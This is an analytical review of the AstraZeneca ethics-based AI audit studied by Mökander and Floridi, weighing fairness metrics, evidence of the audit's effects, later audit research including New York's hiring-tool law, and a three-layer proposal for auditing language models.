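Two of the best-known definitions of fairness are demographic parity and individual fairness. A system satisfies demographic parity if it selects the same share of people from each group, and individual fairness if it treats similar people similarly. Suppose a model looks for candidates for a clinical trial, and 40% of one group and 20% of another meet the medical criteria. If the model selects everyone who qualifies, it treats similar patients alike but selects the two groups at different rates. To equalise the rates, it must either turn away some qualified patients from the first group or accept unqualified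 ones from the second. Mökander and Floridi call the two definitions mutually exclusive. Strictly, a system can satisfy both if the groups do not differ in the relevant respects, but in medicine they often do.

Even a well-chosen metric may miss what people mean by fairness in real life. CDEI doubted that any single concept of fairness would be accepted in every context, and suggested agreeing on several standard measures for people to choose from. This would at least stop each team from inventing its own.

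Another approach is to measure procedures, such as the share of projects with complete documentation. This was closer to AstraZeneca's process audit, which checked whether teams followed good software development practice and had suitable safeguards. Such figures are easier to collect, but also easier to raise without improving anything else. If managers must reach 100% documentation, some will produce thin documents that nobody reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Checklists carry the same risk, which is one reason the external auditor preferred open questions.

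Mökander and Floridi respond that the main purpose of a metric is to prompt deliberation, inform design choices and make the values in a system visible, rather than to decide whether the system is "ethical". The companion paper calls this a question of mindset. The view has some merit. Choosing between demographic parity and individual fairness requires a developer to say what the system is for and who should bear the consequences of its errors, which the developer could avoid if asked only to confirm that the system is "fair".

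Deliberation still needs measurements that people can trust. Mökander and Floridi mention Pareto frontiers as an aid to such discussions. A Pareto frontier is the set of options where improving one quality, such as accuracy, would worsen another, such as equal treatment of groups. It can show a team what it would give up by choosing one model over another. But drawing one requires testing the models and measuring these qualities accurately, which was not part of the AstraZeneca audit.

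Their view also leaves open how anyone would know whether the audit had succeeded. A team might discuss fairness well and then leave its model unchanged, either because that was the right decision or because the discussion made no difference. They also say that companies want to point to tangible improvements, and that audits should include metrics that quantify the behaviour of companies and their AI systems, but a metric meant mainly to start a conversation does not meet that need.

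AstraZeneca could have collected some simple evidence of the audit's effects without defining fairness. It could have asked a sample of employees before and after the audit whether they knew the compliance document. It could also have recorded which design decisions teams changed and why, and measured a few models' errors for different patient groups, then repeated the measurement a year later. None of these figures would prove that the audit had caused a change, and managers could try to game any of them, but they would have given the company something to compare. Mökander and Floridi report no figures of this kind.

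*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype that also uses interviews but adds ratings. An assessor asks each person about their responsibilities at each stage of a system's life. The assessor also rates the process that produced the system and the quality of the outcomes, using a rubric called a "maturity matrix". A company could compare ratings from two successive years to see whether a project had improved on either count. The outcome rating would carry little weight unless someone also tested the system.

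## What the study has been taken to show, and what later work adds (2022–2026)

Mökander and Floridi concluded from the AstraZeneca case that ethics-based audits are most likely to be effective when a company builds them into its existing governance. They also concluded that the main obstacles are ordinary problems of corporate governance, and that management scholars should therefore help design such audits alongside computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers.

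The conclusion about obstacles has good support, because the researchers watched AstraZeneca run into them, but the conclusion about effectiveness has less. It is plausible that staff resist duplicate procedures and that an audit with only an abstract purpose easily turns into box-ticking. However, Mökander and Floridi could not compare AstraZeneca's audit with one run separately from a company's existing governance.

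### What the audit changed inside the company

The best evidence that the audit had an effect is the activity it prompted among managers and business areas before it began. Mökander and Floridi call the audit a catalyst for internal change, arguing that companies usually change slowly and that a fixed event can speed this up. P2's worry about working for the audit's own sake fits that account, but it also suggests that some of the activity might have stopped once the auditor left.

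It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the audit. AstraZeneca's other company-wide measures and the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed that spring, also gave managers reasons to discuss the principles. Mökander and Floridi do not describe any business area that went through the same year without expecting an audit.

One interviewee (P17) came closer to describing an effect on an AI system, saying that the work "pushed me to think about my project in different ways". But P17 was talking about AstraZeneca's own AI Ethics and Governance team, not the external auditor. In the companion paper, Mökander and colleagues describe a similar effect on the company's software developers and clinical experts in general, and attribute it to the effort to implement the principles. Neither paper gives an example of a design decision that changed as a result.

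In his 2023 thesis, Mökander makes the stronger claim that the external auditors challenged a confirmation bias that "had prevented in-house experts from recognising critical flaws". If true, this would be the audit's most important result, but the 2022 paper presents overcoming such bias only as a general advantage of outside reviewers and does not identify any such flaw at AstraZeneca.

However, Mökander's thesis also lists acting on the audit's results among the things AstraZeneca struggled to do. An audit can improve very little if nobody follows its recommendations. The 2022 paper does not describe how the company responded to the auditor's recommendations.

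Mökander and Floridi published very little of what the audit found. According to the thesis, the procedure also stayed private because the external auditor regarded it as a trade secret. Another company therefore cannot repeat the audit, and outside researchers cannot check whether its questions were good.

### Why a completed audit is not proof that audits work

The case shows that an ethics-based process audit is feasible for a large, wealthy company. The time the audit took is a little uncertain, because the thesis includes the external auditor's work in the 2,000 hours and the companion paper does not. A company of AstraZeneca's size could spare the hours either way.

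Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure the effectiveness of ethics-based auditing. Their explanation, that the ethical risks of a particular system are hard to assess, is reasonable. But anyone who cites the study as evidence that such audits work is claiming more than Mökander and Floridi did.

A made-up example shows why the lack of a comparison with unaudited companies matters. Suppose that 40% of AstraZeneca's AI projects had a recorded check for missing patient groups before the audit, and 70% had one a year later. Suppose also that the share at similar drug companies without an audit rose from 40% to 60% over the same year, because they too were preparing for the AI Act. The audit's contribution would then be nearer 10 percentage points than 30.

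Even that would be a result about procedures. Finding out whether patients were better off would require comparing the systems' errors, or the decisions people made with them. Mökander and Floridi had figures for neither, so their study doesn't show how much effect, if any, the audit had.

### Whether AstraZeneca is typical

Mökander and Floridi call AstraZeneca's efforts "highly representative" of the many large firms that had recently adopted AI ethics principles, and name Google, Microsoft, IBM and BMW as examples. They do not compare AstraZeneca with these firms in detail.

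Mökander and colleagues complicate this claim in the companion paper, where they describe the drug industry as "well-positioned to pioneer" AI governance. Drug companies have long handled sensitive data, so they already have ways to identify and control technological risks. They are used to having to follow the law and keep the public's trust, and many approaches to AI ethics borrow from medical ethics. The industry also spends more than $200 billion a year on research and development, which gives it a strong reason to avoid regulatory trouble. Yet Mökander and colleagues also conclude that AstraZeneca's situation "seems highly representative" of other firms with AI principles.

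Both descriptions can be true if one refers to AstraZeneca's difficulties and the other to its ability to complete an audit. Many large firms have independent divisions, outside suppliers and no agreed definition of AI, so the difficulties are probably common. If a company with long experience of quality control struggled with them, a company without that experience may well struggle more. Other firms are less likely to share AstraZeneca's ability to complete an audit. A retailer with no central data office and few written procedures might have little for a process auditor to examine.

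In his thesis, Mökander gives some further support for the claim. Over three years he met numerous companies, audit providers and policymakers interested in ethics-based auditing, and found that most organisations faced similar challenges. Many of these organisations had approached him after reading his work, so they were not a systematic sample. He also accepts that AstraZeneca cannot represent the full range of companies' experiences, and writes that he used the case "to illustrate (not prove)" more general points.

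### Later studies of AI audits

Interviews with a wider group of practitioners suggest that some features of AstraZeneca's audit were common. For *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Auditing* (2024), Daniel Schiff, Stephanie Kelley and Javier Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people in seven countries who worked in or around AI ethics auditing. They found that these audits followed much the same stages as financial audits, but tended to lack strong stakeholder involvement, measures of success and reporting to outsiders. AstraZeneca's audit also reported internally and had no published measure of success.

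AstraZeneca was also unusual in that its external auditor covered all five of the company's principles but ran no technical tests. Schiff and his co-authors found that auditors concentrated on the more technical principles, such as bias, privacy and explainability, and neglected broader social questions. Both studies rely on what practitioners said about their work, so neither can show whether audited systems became safer or fairer.

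New York City's law, by contrast, requires auditors to measure what a system does. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, for example, the "impact ratio" for women is 40/50, or 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

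Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the American institute Data & Society interviewed people working under this law for *Auditing Work* (2024). They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. One reason was that it did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so in practice companies decided. AstraZeneca had a similar problem with the scope of its principles, although no law was involved.

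In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for published audits on the websites of 391 employers and found them for 18, just under 5%. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some might not use such a tool or might have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. But an outsider cannot distinguish these employers from those that ignored the requirement.

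A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller also found weak enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

New York's audits produce figures that AstraZeneca's did not, and job applicants can read them if the employer publishes them. But these studies and the official review examined how the law operated, not whether hiring became fairer. They show that a legal duty to run output tests achieves little if companies can decide that it does not apply to them and the regulator rarely checks, but they do not show that the tests improve conduct.

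### The verdict in Mökander's thesis

Mökander found that ethics-based auditing has "significant conceptual, technical, and institutional limitations", but concluded that a well-designed and well-run audit can help an organisation identify and reduce some of the ethical risks of its systems. He also feared that academic researchers had overstated the merits of such audits, and that this could waste resources and give people a false sense of security. His caution carries some weight because he had spent years developing the method.

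He saw staff motivation as one of the limits at AstraZeneca. His interviews suggested that managers and developers were more interested in building new systems than in documenting their work or meeting auditors. He thought that companies trying to save money might cut the open-ended discussions, which he considered the most valuable part of an audit.

Mökander set five conditions for an audit to be both feasible and effective. AstraZeneca's audit met few of them in full.

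| Condition in Mökander's thesis | AstraZeneca's audit in 2021 |
|---|---|
| A regular procedure, with its method and results open to those concerned | The method was a trade secret, and the results went to decision-makers inside the company |
| A clear scope and a standard that auditors can apply | The company had a compliance document but no AI inventory, and business areas could refine the scope |
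| Continuous monitoring, including of systems' outputs | The audit was a single exercise lasting 14 weeks, with no detailed review of outputs |
| A combination of process and technical audits | It was a process audit only |
| External auditors who answer to policymakers or an independent industry body | An outside firm did the work, but AstraZeneca hired it |

By this standard, the AstraZeneca audit, which supplied most of the thesis's new evidence, was not a good example of an effective audit. It may still have been useful, and a company's first attempt may reasonably be modest. The conditions also need testing, because Mökander drew them from theory, earlier research and the AstraZeneca case without comparing audits that met them with audits that did not.

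### Three layers for auditing language models

The thesis also contains a proposal for auditing large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on vast amounts of text and that companies can adapt to many tasks. Mökander developed the proposal with Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Floridi. An auditor can check whether a system built for one task does that task acceptably. This is harder with a language model, because its developer may not know what other companies will use it for. The proposal therefore divides the work into three kinds of audit.

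**Governance audits** examine the company that develops the model. Auditors check whether the company has complete and adequate procedures for managing quality and risk, and whether it learns from problems that appear after release.

**Model audits** examine the model itself after initial training but before release. Auditors test its performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, and report its limitations.

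**Application audits** examine a product built on the model. Auditors first check it against ethics principles and then assess its effects on users, other groups and the environment. Auditing continues after launch, because people may use the product in ways nobody tested.

The audits are meant to inform one another. For example, if a drug company used a language model to draft plans for clinical trials, a model audit might find that the model often made mistakes when summarising long documents. The application auditor would then check whether the company had allowed for this, perhaps by having a specialist compare each draft with the original papers. If errors still got through, the record of them would go to the model's developer, and a governance auditor would check that the developer had a procedure for acting on it.

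AstraZeneca's experience is mainly relevant to governance audits, and Mökander himself classes the exercise as one. The in-depth reviews examined particular projects, as an application audit would, but did not test the systems' outputs. Even as a governance audit, the exercise only loosely matches the proposal, which is meant for companies that develop language models and release them to others, whereas AstraZeneca mostly built or bought AI for its own use.

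The proposal also weakens one argument for AstraZeneca's approach, that process audits need less access to confidential material. In the thesis, Mökander writes that governance auditors need the most access of the three, because they must see internal documents and facilities and talk to staff. Application auditors can often work from public information and tests of a product's inputs and outputs.

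Model audits could have helped with AstraZeneca's supplier problem. If an independent auditor had examined a vendor's model and published its limitations, AstraZeneca could have used that report without seeing the training data. Vendors would have had to agree to such audits, and Mökander acknowledges that the institutions to conduct them did not yet exist. He also notes that auditors lack good measures of qualities such as truthfulness, and that some harms, such as the loss of translators' jobs, call for political reform instead.

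### What AstraZeneca has disclosed since

AstraZeneca's use of AI has grown since the audit. According to the business school IMD, the company now uses generative AI to help design molecules and draft clinical trial protocols.

AstraZeneca also tells investors more plainly what could go wrong. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), as filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warns that AI systems can amplify discrimination, malfunction, produce results that are hard to explain and "cause direct harm to individuals or groups". It says these risks may grow as the company uses AI more in sensitive areas such as clinical trials and medical decisions, and that commercial pressure to adopt AI creates new risks. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves legally, so the warnings are better evidence of AstraZeneca's concerns than of how well it manages the risks.

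An undated job advertisement, WORK180's *Senior Director, AI Governance*, suggests that AstraZeneca has also sought senior staff for this work. The role requires at least 12 years' relevant experience, including in risk management and preparing for audits. In a drug company, those audits could be inspections by medicines regulators, so the advertisement does not show that AstraZeneca was planning another ethics-based audit.

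In the annual report's discussion of AI risks, AstraZeneca mentions measures for complying with privacy and AI laws, but not a repeat of the 2021 audit or an AI inventory. The company may have done both without mentioning them there. Investors cannot tell from this discussion whether an auditor today could choose projects from a complete list or would still have to rely on the business areas to propose them.
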